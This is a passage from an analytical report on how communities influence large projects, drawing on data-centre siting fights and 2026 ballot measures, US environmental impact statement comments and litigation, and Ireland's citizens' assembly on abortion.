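The agreement did not determine whether the data centres would be built, since the zoning officer had already found them lawful. Its clearest contribution is on noise. Reber, in *Data center noise won't be regulated by Lancaster city ordinances*, reported in 2025 that the city's noise rules did not cover industrial noise, and so would not have applied to the cooling fans or backup generators. The developer had published a study claiming that the site would add no noise, so the agreement may have changed little in the design, but it made the developer's claim binding. The water cap of 20,000 gallons a day may have changed even less. The previous user consumed at least 100,000 gallons a day, but the river basin commission must approve any use above 20,000, so the developers already had a reason to stay below that level.

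In return, the city promised not to apply the new zoning rules it was preparing for data centres to the project. The promise covers the western campus only if the owner submits plans within two years. The council passed the rules in July 2026 and exempted both sites. Residents at the meeting said the projects had blindsided them and asked for a pause, but the city had already given up its chance to apply the new rules. It may have given up little, because a city representative had said in August 2025 that the old rules would govern Arcoleo's appeal whatever the council did next, WITF (2025) reported. The new rules matter more for later projects, because they reduce the number of properties that could host a data centre from about 200 to 16 and require a public hearing for each.

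### Refusals in East Vincent and Urbana

In East Vincent, also in Pennsylvania, opponents organised before the township's supervisors had made a decision. A developer wanted to build 1.9 million square feet of data centre, nearly as much as the three Lancaster buildings combined, on the grounds of the former Pennhurst state hospital. Opponents were attending the supervisors' meetings by December 2025, and the supervisors refused the application on 21 May 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Officials deny controversial 1.9 million square foot data center* (2026) calls this a win for residents but adds that the developer planned to appeal. Because a Pennsylvania township cannot ban data centres outright, the supervisors will probably have to defend their reasons in court.

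The refusal also applies only in East Vincent. The developer can still look for land in another township, where residents would have to start their own campaign. If it built there, participation would have protected one community without reducing the number of data centres.

Residents elsewhere in Pennsylvania organised too late. In June 2026 a judge dismissed two appeals against a data centre in East Whiteland, one of them as "filed well out of time", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Opponents had been turning up for months, but the zoning decision they challenged dated from 2018 and the approval of the plans from 2024. Even a moratorium, a temporary halt to new approvals, does not always help. *Upper Burrell residents decry transparency as data center progresses despite moratorium* (Hollie, 2026) describes a township where a project kept advancing despite a moratorium and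 a lawsuit.

The council in Urbana, Ohio, reversed itself and removed data centres from the uses its zoning code permitted. Less than two weeks before the final vote, the developer, Thor, had bought nearly 100 more acres for about $3.4 million. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council reverses data center zoning change* reported that the vote's effect on the project was unclear. In November the town's voters approved an outright ban. This gives opponents some protection against another reversal, because a later council could have restored the old zoning by an ordinary vote.

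Councillors may have had their own doubts, so it is hard to know how far residents caused such decisions. City of Linn Valley's *Where the data-center and battery-storage question stands* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence, because in it an official describes withdrawing support for a zoning change after informal online polls showed about 85 per cent opposed and residents repeatedly objected in person. This is a politician's own account, but the official had publicly supported the proposal beforehand, so the change of position is real.

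Other councils have paused data centre development while they consider new rules. Lexington, Kentucky, paused permits, development plans and zoning changes for data centres in June 2026 and later extended the pause to 31 October 2027, according to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026). Cleveland's pause on new standalone data centres was for three months, with the option of three more, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026). A moratorium may therefore end in a ban, stricter conditions or approval.

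### The ballot measures of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40 of them, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a consultancy's count of 45 measures, also with one exception. Six measures earlier in the year had all gone against data centres too.

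The 50 measures Montminy found for 2026, including some due in December, vary widely in legal force. He sorts them into four groups.

| Type of measure | Number in 2026 | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or moratorium | 24 | Prohibits data centres or pauses permits, often only above 25 megawatts of peak demand | Piqua, Ohio, banned them outright |
| Advisory question | 10 | Tells officials what voters want, without binding them | Bloomington, Illinois, asked whether to pause development |
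| Vote on a specific project | 9 | Upholds or overturns a rezoning, bond or development agreement | Clarksville, Arkansas, put the financing of a project to a vote |
| Approval or zoning rule | 7 | Adds a step or condition for future projects | Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires a vote on large projects |

The Janesville rule gives residents the most lasting power. It covers undeveloped parts of a former General Motors site, where a developer has proposed an $8 billion campus. According to Ballotpedia News, any project there costing more than $450 million now needs approval from a majority of voters, and a revised version of a rejected plan needs another referendum. The developer therefore has to persuade the public as well as the council. The Clarksville votes, scheduled for 1 December, were narrower. They concerned up to $55 billion in bonds and would not directly decide whether the data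 centre is built (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

The near-unanimous results overstate how heavily the whole country would vote against data centres, because most of the measures arose where opponents had already organised. In September, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) counted 38 measures for the year, of which 31 had qualified through citizens' petitions. Still, the opposition extends beyond these towns. 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction in a university poll reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). But campaigners for a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July, and now aim for 2027.

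The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. Residents had proposed requiring large industrial projects to go through an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and a written decision backed by substantial evidence. Voters rejected the proposal by 325 to 105, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The measure would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital was already building in the town, and the mayor, who opposed the measure, objected to treating the result as a simple verdict on data centres. Because the vote was about a procedure for future projects, it is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than a vote for a particular data centre would have been.

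### Promises to host communities

Rogelberg reports that companies such as OpenAI are responding to the new restrictions by promising perks and community benefits. Many of these offers are informal, and Daniel Metzger, a lawyer at Columbia University, told Spotlight PA (2026) that they are not always legally enforceable. Anti-bribery laws also make it hard for a town to accept a benefit explicitly in exchange for approving a project, though it can sign a binding agreement on benefits connected to the harm the project may do. This may be why Lancaster's draft states that the agreement is unconnected to the city's permits.

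Even written promises can be weak. In St. Louis, a developer agreed to make "reasonable efforts" to get half of a data centre's power from renewable sources within five years. If it misses that target, it need only "endeavor" to buy credits. An annual payment is easier to check. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, negotiated one from operators for each data centre, according to Third Way, a think tank. In Pima County, Arizona, supervisors voted 3–2 for an agreement in which the developer Beale offered $15 million in community investments and pledged to match all its energy use with renewable energy. Union members spoke in favour of the agreement and a local coalition spoke against it, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

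Outsiders can't check whether a promise is kept unless they can read it. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that some of the eight had to be obtained through public records requests. Lancaster's agreement is public, but the only regular report it requires covers clean energy, so residents have to find out about hiring and water themselves. Both Lancaster data centres were still under construction in July 2026, so the city could not yet check whether they complied with the limits on their operation.

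Applied Digital told Rogelberg that it goes well beyond the legal requirements for public meetings. But in Harwood, the mayor signed a non-disclosure agreement with the company in July 2025, and Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the ballot measure, says residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began that September. On his account, any meetings came too late for residents to influence the choice of site.

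### Why this leverage does not reach the models

Lancaster's agreement covers noise, water, trees, lighting and the type of fence, but not what the computers may be used for. The owners are landlords whose first tenant is CoreWeave, which supplies computing for developing and deploying AI, so a firm that releases a model trained there may not be a party to the agreement. A company that releases models would be more directly involved in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Ballotpedia News describes plans for a $15 billion campus that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Local approval settles whether the campus is built and on what terms, but OpenAI would still decide which models to release.

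Refusals could affect AI development indirectly if enough of them made computing scarcer or more expensive. Local opposition has already disrupted the plans of some of the world's richest companies, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). But a company with less computing than it wanted still decides what to release, when and with which safeguards, and the people who stopped the building have no say. They also may not be the people the model will affect, most of whom live nowhere near a data centre.

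## Public comments on US environmental impact statements

Town councils settle most disputes over data centres, but dams, pipelines and long power lines often need federal land, money or permits, which brings them under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). People who will live beside the project can then write to the agency in charge. Unlike the Los Angeles coalition, which could withhold its support from AEG, they cannot withhold anything the agency needs. Traditionally, they had a right to an answer and could sue if it was poor.

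### From notice to decision

Suppose a company wants to run a power line across federal land. The agency that manages the land usually starts with an environmental assessment, a short study of the likely effects. If the effects look minor, the agency publishes a finding of no significant impact and the review ends. Otherwise, it prepares a full environmental impact statement. In *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, Ruple, Pleune and Heiny estimate that federal agencies make about 50,000 decisions a year under the Act, and that 1 per cent of these involve a full statement.

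Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, describe the traditional sequence for a full statement:

1. The agency publishes a notice of intent, which announces that it will prepare a statement.
2. During scoping, it asks the public and other authorities which effects and alternatives it should study.
3. It publishes a draft statement, which describes the project and its surroundings, compares the effects of several alternatives and explains which one the agency prefers. For the power line, the alternatives might be two other routes, a buried section and no line at all.
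4. The public can comment on the draft, typically for 45 days.
5. The agency publishes a final statement, which includes its responses to the comments, usually in an appendix.
6. After a further wait, typically 30 days, the agency issues a record of decision with its choice, its reasons and the mitigation it will carry out.

The draft matters most to commenters because it is the first document with enough detail to criticise. It also takes a long time to read. Male, Mahr and colleagues (2023), in *Comments to the White House Council on Environmental Quality*, report that the statements in a University of Arizona database average 1,084 pages. A neighbour would have to read 24 pages a day to finish one of that length before a 45-day deadline.

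The agency has to answer each issue that commenters raise, however many people raise it. Jeff Ruch of the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) explains in the group's *Public comments how to make yours count* that one letter raising five issues needs an answer on all five, while a hundred letters about the same issue need only one answer. A campaign therefore gains little by sending more letters that make the same point, whether people or AI systems write them.

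Because the Act prescribes only a procedure, preparing a statement "will never force an agency to change the course of action it proposes", as a federal appeals court repeated in *Center for Biological Diversity v. FERC*. Nelson writes in *Pluralism and the Environment Revisited* that some critics have therefore dismissed the Act as a mere paperwork law. An agency could receive 10,000 letters against the power line, answer every argument in them and approve the line exactly as the company proposed it.

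### How often agencies change their plans

Even so, agencies often change their plans, according to Stava and Thogmartin, who examined 108 impact statements spanning 22 years. They recorded three kinds of change and whether the agency credited public comments for each.

| Change | Statements with the change | Statements in which the agency credited comments |
|---|---|---|
| Modified alternatives | 78 of 108 | 69 |
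| Modified mitigation plan | 45 of 108 | 45 |
| New preferred alternative | 21 of 104 | 21 |

The study's headline figure is that comments led to substantive changes in 62 per cent of cases. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because 69 of 108 is already 64 per cent, and the overall figure cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Perhaps some modified alternatives were too minor to count as substantive. In the abstract, the share of cases in which comments led to an "entirely new" preferred alternative is 11 per cent, but 21 of 104 is 20 per cent. That phrase may refer to a narrower group, such as options missing from the draft. Neither gap is explained in the abstract, so the counts are safer to use than the percentages.

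These figures come from the agencies' own accounts, which may explain the perfect scores in the last two rows. An agency might revise its mitigation plan because of a new field survey or a smaller budget, but the agencies credited the public in all 45 cases.

Ulibarri and colleagues looked for the influence of comments without relying on agencies' own accounts of it, and found none. They studied water and energy projects in California whose final statements appeared between 2012 and 2017. They could obtain the draft, the comments and the final statement for 27 of the 47 projects. They measured how much of each document dealt with seven topics: water, air, biodiversity, habitat, scenery, society and culture, and climate change.

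To do this, they listed telltale phrases for each topic and used them to label sentences from thousands of federal review documents. They then trained a neural network on 20,000 labelled sentences per topic, so that it could also recognise relevant sentences that contained none of the listed phrases. They included Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects, such as beer, as examples of sentences about none of the topics. The network then sorted every sentence in the 27 sets of documents.

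The researchers reasoned that an agency that takes comments seriously should write more about the topics commenters care about. If letters about a dam focus on fish, fish should take up a larger share of the final statement than of the draft. The comments often differed in emphasis from the drafts, but the final statements did not shift towards the comments. For every topic, the average change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A typical final statement was 23 pages longer than its draft, with much the same mix of topics.

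Both studies can be right, because a project can change without any shift in the topics of the statement. Suppose the draft for the power line has ten pages on birds, and commenters point out that three towers would stand beside an eagles' nest. The agency moves the towers, and the final version still has ten pages on birds. Stava and Thogmartin would record a modified alternative, while Ulibarri and colleagues would record no change. If the agency instead left the towers in place and added 20 pages about eagles, the two results would be reversed.

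Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge that an agency could reverse its conclusion about an endangered species without changing the number of words. They noticed no substantial reversals in the statements they read by hand, and doubt that these are common. But most concessions are smaller, and their method could easily miss a moved tower or a new noise barrier. They also excluded the agencies' replies to comments when they compared the final statements with the drafts. Only about a third of the sentences in the statements fitted any of the seven topics.

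Where the towers stand matters more to people living near the power line than how many pages discuss birds, so Stava and Thogmartin's measure is closer to what participation is for. Its weakness is that it relies on the agency's own account. Together, the studies suggest that agencies often adjust a project after receiving comments but seldom rethink what the review is about. Neither study shows what the agencies would have decided if nobody had commented.

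### Influence before the draft

Such comparisons miss the concessions that agencies make before the draft, some of which may date from scoping. Ulibarri and colleagues found that agencies often considered ten or more alternatives during scoping and kept only a few for the draft, of which one or two had a real chance of being chosen. Agencies may have dropped some of the others because the public objected during scoping, but few public records of scoping exist, so researchers cannot easily tell how often this happens.

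Agencies and companies can also change a project to avoid a full statement. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* describes legal scholar Brad Karkkainen's argument that agencies reduce a project's harm until a shorter review is enough. The company in the example might route its line around a wetland for this reason, and a study of full statements would not include that change. But an agency may also give up useful work, such as managing a forest to reduce the risk of fire, to avoid the review.

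Legal Planet also says that the Act affects whom agencies hire. A department full of civil engineers that has to study the effects of its dams on fish will need fisheries scientists, who are likely to care about fish and to say so in internal meetings. Ulibarri and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hansen and colleagues in 2013, that an impact statement had little influence on the final decisions, but the working group formed to prepare it did influence them. If these accounts are right, environmental review has changed some projects more through specialists inside the process than through letters from outside. That would count in favour of the Act, but it is weaker evidence for public comment.

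### Whose comments count

Agencies have a duty to respond to comments, but a 2014 study by Eckerd, cited by Ulibarri and colleagues, found that more than half of the comments on impact statements received only minimal acknowledgement, and as many as 80 per cent did at some agencies. Organised interest groups were more likely than individual residents to get a substantive response. The duty itself may explain part of this difference, because an agency has to defend its flood model when a group's hydrologist challenges it, but has nothing to analyse when a resident writes that she loves the valley. *Public Comment Periods and Federal Environmental Impact Statements* reports that citizens often feel disenfranchised throughout the process.

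There are larger studies of federal rule-making, in which agencies also publish drafts and take comments. These are only indirect evidence about impact statements, since a national pollution rule attracts different participants from a local dam. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, by Judge-Lord, examined about 25,000 draft and final policy documents from 40 agencies between 1993 and 2020, along with 42 million comments, looking for references to environmental justice, the principle that pollution and other environmental harms should not fall more heavily on some communities than on others.

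When comments raised environmental justice, agencies were more likely to add it to a policy whose draft had not mentioned it. The chance rose with the number of comments, and the link was strongest at agencies whose missions concern the environment or the distribution of resources. But agencies addressed the subject so rarely to begin with that most final policies still ignored it after activists had raised it.

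An agency may add a paragraph about environmental justice without changing the policy, so Judge-Lord read a random sample of 182 rule-making processes to see who got the changes they asked for. Local environmental justice groups and tribal governments were among the least likely to succeed, although they often represent the people most exposed to the harm. A policy was more likely to change when public interest law organisations raised the issue. These organisations may choose the strongest cases, but an agency also has a reason to listen to someone who could take it to court.

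GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* describes an analysis of about 1,000 large letter-writing campaigns aimed at 21 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed between 2012 and 2016. The agency responded to most of the comments, but the campaigns do not seem to have changed the substance of the rules. This need not contradict Judge-Lord's finding that numbers help, because it is easier to get an agency to mention a concern than to act on it.

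Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* studied economically important rules and likewise found that modest requests succeed most often. Agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. The share was more than half when commenters only wanted clearer wording, and much lower when they wanted a different policy. A researcher who counted every revision as influence would miss this difference.

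### The threat of a lawsuit

According to *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023), members of Congress did not discuss judicial review of environmental studies when they debated the Act. Judicial review has nevertheless become commenters' main source of leverage. People who believe an agency broke the procedural rules can sue in federal court, and a judge can halt the project until the agency corrects its mistakes. The agency may then approve the same project again. During the delay, however, the developer may be paying interest on loans, losing customers or facing higher steel prices, so even a lawsuit that cannot permanently stop a project gives the developer a reason to settle with opponents.

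Commenting also helps people prepare for a lawsuit. Courts can refuse to consider an objection that the challenger did not first raise with the agency, and in the case against the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the judges dismissed some of the environmental group's arguments for that reason. An agency that receives a detailed comment therefore knows it may have to defend its answer in court.

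Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large transport and energy projects that completed a full impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 28 per cent of them before they were built, and 89 per cent of the disputed projects faced a claim under NEPA. Opponents sued over nearly two-thirds of solar projects, 50 per cent of pipelines, 38 per cent of wind farms and 31 per cent of transmission lines like the one in the example. The high figures for solar and wind show that the Act is as useful to opponents of clean energy as to opponents of oil and gas.

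These rates do not measure how much the opponents gained. Energy sectors with more private finance had more lawsuits and more cancelled projects, but they also completed a larger share of their projects than the transport sectors did. Bennon and Wilson report correlations, and a project that attracts a lawsuit may be cancelled for other reasons, such as weak finances or an unsuitable site.

Defenders of the Act often cite a much lower figure from Ruple and Race's *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020), which reviewed 1,499 federal court opinions and estimated that only about one in 450 decisions under the Act was challenged in court. Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* accepts the data but disputes the interpretation. Full statements make up less than 1 per cent of reviews and the shorter environmental assessments about 5 per cent, so most of the 450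 are routine actions that hardly anyone would challenge. The opinions, from 2001 to 2013, average about 115 a year. That is tiny compared with 50,000 decisions a year, but substantial compared with the 188 final statements that Male and colleagues give as the yearly average, even though the opinions also cover shorter reviews. An official preparing a full statement for a large project has good reason to expect a lawsuit.

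Many of the legal challenges have merit. In *Law Professor Letter House NEPA Hearing* (2018), a group of law professors told Congress that environmental organisations win these cases at least as often as challengers win administrative cases in general. They took this as evidence that the lawsuits are not mainly a way to stall. But the threat of delay can also help a challenger who would eventually lose, and the people it helps most are those who can afford lawyers.

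### The case that comments cause delay

The leverage that helps opponents of a bad project can also delay a good one. Mackenzie and Ruiz, in *No, NEPA really is a problem*, argue that environmental review will obstruct much of the more than $540 billion the United States was due to invest in clean energy over a decade. They say that, on average, a review takes 4.5 years and runs to thousands of pages.

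The 45-day comment period can explain little of this, because it is less than 3 per cent of 4.5 years. The more serious criticism is that agencies spend years making their statements withstand every possible comment and lawsuit. Bennon and Wilson report that state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements in the summer of 1971, most of them under 15 pages long. The growth from 15 pages to more than 1,000 is consistent with this criticism, although agencies today also have many more environmental laws to consider.

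Defenders of the Act reply that the main problem is a shortage of staff. Ruple and colleagues studied more than 41,000 US Forest Service decisions over 16 years. They found a median of 2.8 years for a full statement and attributed most delays to a lack of staff or expertise, according to *PALS database hits the permitting reform big time* (2022). This median and the critics' average of 4.5 years can both be right, because a few extremely slow reviews raise an average much more than a median, and the Forest Service is only one agency. The staff shortage and the critics' explanation could also both contribute to delays, since an agency with too few specialists will take even longer if it has to write 1,000 pages that can survive a lawsuit.

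Stava, Emerson and colleagues, writing in the Arizona Daily Star, say they did their research to test the claim that public comments waste time. They credit better-funded permitting offices and closer coordination between agencies with helping to shorten reviews by 28 per cent in recent years, and so argue that strict time limits are not the only way to speed reviews up. Ruple and Race warn that aggressive streamlining could backfire, because an agency in a hurry may find it harder to prove that it took the "hard look" at environmental effects that courts require, and so face more lawsuits. Their warning assumes that judges will continue to enforce this standard strictly.

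### What happened when the duty weakened

In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to be less strict when reviewing agencies' environmental studies. The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned a proposed railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The Court said that some judges had taken "an aggressive role in policing agency compliance with NEPA" and that a "course correction of sorts" was necessary (quoted in a letter from the environmental law group Earthjustice, 2025). Agencies must still study environmental effects, but the ruling made it harder to challenge a superficial study or a superficial answer to a comment.

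The rules behind the comment period were repealed at about the same time. Breakthrough Institute's *The NEPA Everyone Is Arguing About Doesn’t Exist Anymore* explains that the Act itself never required a draft statement and originally did not require agencies to ask for public comments. In 2023 Congress added a comment stage, but only when the agency announces the project. The other requirements, including the draft statement, came from regulations issued by the White House Council on Environmental Quality. The Council has now repealed them, after federal courts concluded in 2024 and 2025 that it had no power to issue binding regulations.

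The Department of the Interior then replaced many of its own rules with a handbook that makes both the draft and public comment on it optional. Earthjustice objected that people have little to respond to when an agency has only announced a project. In the power line example, residents would know a line was coming but might not know which route the agency preferred or which birds the line would harm. Not every agency made this change. FERC's staff guidance, for example, still required a draft.

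Interior has used its new freedom several times. It approved the Velvet-Wood uranium and vanadium mine under emergency procedures after an 11-day review, about a quarter of the time the public would traditionally have had just to comment on a draft. In mid-2025 it approved a federal coal lease at Black Butte without a draft statement. According to the Breakthrough Institute, staff who work on environmental reviews have noticed that the usual comment periods have stopped. Opponents have challenged these shortcuts in court.

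These cases are some of the best evidence of why agencies listened before. They suggest that at least some of the comments' earlier influence depended on the duty to publish a draft and the threat of a lawsuit. Earthjustice cites Stava and Thogmartin's figures to argue that agencies change their plans in response to comments because the comments are valuable, but if that were the only reason, Interior would have had little reason to do without them once it had the choice. Interior's conduct does not clearly show what officials would choose for themselves, however, because a presidential order had told agencies to put efficiency and certainty ahead of other objectives.

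Even so, courts have sometimes protected comment periods. In *Montana Wildlife Federation v. Haaland*, a federal appeals court ruled against the Bureau of Land Management for cutting the time for comments on oil and gas lease sales from 30 days to ten. The judges found that the bureau had put speed ahead of informed public comment without an adequate reason. But the ruling came in January 2025, four months before the Supreme Court called for more deference to agencies.

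The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, proposed that Congress limit lawsuits and, in return, write the draft statement and the comment period into law. It liked a provision in an earlier bill, the SPEED Act, that would have allowed only people who had commented on a review to sue over it. This would have given agencies a reason to publish drafts, because a comment period would reduce the number of possible challengers and reveal their objections early. But the bill also required each comment to be "unique", which could have shut out neighbours who shared a complaint about noise or traffic, so the institute suggested dropping that condition. *Price Of Speed*, a 2026 comment in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, criticises the reform effort as a whole, arguing that the administration exploited a sincere wish to build faster in order to weaken safeguards, without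 making sure that the public would benefit.

Congress has since changed the Act. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 30 September 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*). The Senate passed it in November by 62 to 33, and President Trump signed it on 3 December. *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that the law sets new limits on the duration of lawsuits and on the scope and length of environmental reviews. It also makes issued permits harder to revoke, which renewable energy companies wanted after the Trump administration had put obstacles in their way.

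According to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026), trade unions and the clean energy industry supported the law, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it. Judge-Lord had earlier found that tribal governments were among the commenters least likely to get what they asked for. The law limits lawsuits, and shorter lawsuits should reduce the cost of delay for developers, which should in turn reduce the pressure on agencies to answer comments well. The size of that reduction will depend on the procedures agencies write and how courts interpret the new limits.

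## Ireland's assembly on abortion

Members of a citizens' assembly usually have even less leverage than people who comment on an impact statement, because they cannot sue a government that rejects their advice. Yet many accounts credit an Irish assembly with ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. The assembly recommended abortion on request in April 2017, voters removed the constitutional ban in May 2018, and parliament passed a new law that December.

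### From the ban to the new law

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's. A 2013 law allowed abortion only where a woman's life was at risk. ConstitutionNet's *The Irish Referendum on Abortion* explains that the courts would have struck down anything more liberal, so any government that wanted to relax the ban first had to win a referendum. Thousands of women travelled to Britain for abortions or took illegally imported pills. CIPS's *From Populist to Deliberative Constitutionalism* traces the movement for change to the 2012 death of Savita Halappanavar, a pregnant woman, which many people blamed on the amendment's effect on doctors.

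The centre-right party Fine Gael promised a citizens' assembly on the amendment in its 2016 manifesto. After the election it formed a minority government that needed the support of Katherine Zappone, an independent member of parliament who insisted on the assembly. A market research company recruited 99 members door to door, matching the population by sex, age, social class and region. It turned away anyone who campaigned on the topics or intended to.

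Mary Laffoy, the Supreme Court judge who chaired the assembly, described its proceedings in an account published by Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2017). Over five weekends the members heard 25 experts and 17 advocacy and other groups, and the public sent in more than 13,000 submissions. The members then voted in four ballots, each depending on the one before. Eighty-seven per cent opposed keeping the constitutional article in full, and 56 per cent preferred replacing it to deleting it. In the third ballot, 57 per cent chose a replacement that would expressly allow parliament to legislate on abortion. The fourth covered 13 possible grounds for a legal abortion, and all won a majority. Support ranged from 99 per cent for a serious physical risk to the woman's life to 64 per cent for abortion with no restriction on the reason.

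The choice to replace the article confused some observers, because campaigners had been calling for its repeal. *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly* (Carolan, 2017) explains that several judges had suggested the constitution protected the unborn even without the article, so simply deleting it might have led to years of litigation over whether parliament could legislate on abortion at all.

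A committee of 21 politicians from both houses of parliament examined the recommendations between September and December 2017. The table shows what happened to four of them.

| Subject | Assembly | Parliamentary committee | Outcome in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Replace the article with a power to legislate | Delete the article | Replaced with a power to legislate |
| Abortion for any reason | Up to 12 weeks | Up to 12 weeks, through family doctors | Up to 12 weeks, after a three-day wait |
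| Serious but non-fatal foetal abnormality | Up to 22 weeks | Not a legal ground | Not a legal ground |
| Socio-economic reasons | Up to 22 weeks | Not a separate ground | Not a separate ground |

The committee voted 14 to 6 for deletion, according to the Oireachtas' *Joint Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution debate* (2017). Members argued that new wording was unnecessary and would confuse voters. The Attorney General then advised the government to make parliament's power explicit, which brought the proposal back towards the assembly's version. On 25 May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters approved the proposal, according to RTÉ's *Eight things we learned about the voters*.

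De Londras (2018), in *The Citizens’ Assembly and the Disciplining of Activist Demands*, attributes the three-day wait to the cabinet, which also kept criminal penalties for people other than the pregnant woman. Another account attributes the wait to the committee, but the list of the committee's recommendations in The Journal's *Repeal simpliciter* does not include a waiting period.

### What would have happened without it

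Public opinion had moved well before the assembly began. *Constitutional Change Outside the Courts* (Carolan, 2020) cites newspaper polls in which 68 per cent of respondents wanted a referendum to liberalise the law in October 2014, and 75 per cent wanted one to repeal or relax the ban in October 2016. Several smaller parties had promised a referendum in their manifestos. Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, who studied the assembly from the inside, write in *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (2020) that the government "felt forced to act".

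The assembly seems to have persuaded few voters. RTÉ (2018), the national broadcaster, ran an exit poll with an effective sample of 3,779 voters. Seventy-five per cent said they had always known how they would vote, 8 per cent said they had decided after the Halappanavar case, and 1 per cent said they had decided after the assembly. People may misremember how they made up their minds, but 1 per cent is hard to reconcile with the assembly having persuaded the country. Farrell and colleagues point to another analysis, in which voters who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote Yes, though those voters probably differed from the rest in other ways too.

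The assembly may even have delayed the vote. Ministers had been saying that a referendum was likely at some stage, and Carolan reports a suspicion that a weak government with a departing leader was using the assembly to put off the vote. But Fine Gael had promised only an assembly. The constitution required a referendum before the law could change, but nothing required the government to hold one, and the ban had already outlasted several expert groups and parliamentary committees.

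The case that the assembly influenced the content of the reform is stronger than the case that it prompted the reform. Many people who wanted to relax the ban did not want abortion on request. Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, cites a poll from May 2017 in which only 23 per cent favoured legal abortion "in all circumstances". Days after the assembly's vote, Carolan judged that its proposals were more liberal than most members of parliament would have put forward themselves. A year later the government went into the referendum with a published draft law that allowed abortion for any reason up to 12 weeks. *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment* (Walsh, 2020) concludes that the assembly may have put abortion on request on the political agenda and helped politicians agree on the form of the amendment, but did not provide the basic impetus for reform.

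The committee's records support part of this conclusion. One member, proposing that the law treat risks to physical and mental health alike, said she had included the point because 72 per cent of the assembly had voted for it. The evidence on the 12-week rule is less direct. According to a minister's summary in the Oireachtas' *Seanad Éireann debate* (2018), the committee accepted that abortion should be legal after rape, doubted that a law could make rape a workable ground, and therefore recommended abortion for any reason in early pregnancy. The committee might have reached this solution without the assembly, but the list it was working through already included abortion for any reason, which had won a 64 per cent majority.

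The referendum asked whether parliament should be able to legislate on abortion, and 66.4 per cent voted Yes. The nearest equivalent in the assembly was the 87 per cent vote against keeping the article in full. By that comparison, the assembly was about 21 percentage points more liberal than the electorate. Involve compares the referendum result with the assembly's 64 per cent vote instead, and takes their closeness as a sign that the assembly reflected public opinion, but that vote was on a different question.

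Some of this gap probably existed before the members heard any evidence. Farrell and colleagues were not allowed to ask about abortion until the third weekend, when 62 per cent of the members who replied favoured change. That matched a national poll taken at about the same time, but only 9 per cent of members were opposed, compared with 23 per cent of the public. The researchers suspect that conservatives had declined to join. The members who changed their views over the remaining weekends had mostly been undecided, and they became more liberal. The final vote therefore reflected both who agreed to take part and what they learned, and the surveys cannot show how much each contributed.

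### Sharing responsibility for a contested decision

Politicians could learn public opinion from polls, but the assembly gave them people to share responsibility for the decision. In the 2018 Senate debate, one senator recalled Jim Kemmy, a Limerick politician who had spoken out against the Eighth Amendment and lost his seat in 1982 after what the senator called a vicious campaign. A politician who supported abortion on request in 2017 could point to 99 ordinary citizens who had studied the evidence and recommended it, to a cross-party committee that had examined their work, and to the voters, who would make the final decision.

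In her doctoral thesis, *Citizen-led Constitutional Reform*, Quill (2025) tested this idea by interviewing committee members. She found that the assembly had increased their confidence and their sense that liberalising the law in a similar way was legitimate. The finding fits the sequence of events, though politicians may like to credit the public for a decision that turned out to be popular.

Ireland's Constitutional Convention had earlier served a similar purpose for same-sex marriage. When Fine Gael and the Labour Party formed a coalition in 2011, only Labour had committed itself to same-sex marriage. The two parties referred the question to the Convention, which consisted of 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. Seventy-nine per cent of its members recommended the change, Fine Gael came to support it, and 62 per cent of voters approved it in 2015. Walsh finds it difficult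 to say whether the Convention changed minds or simply gave attitudes time to evolve.

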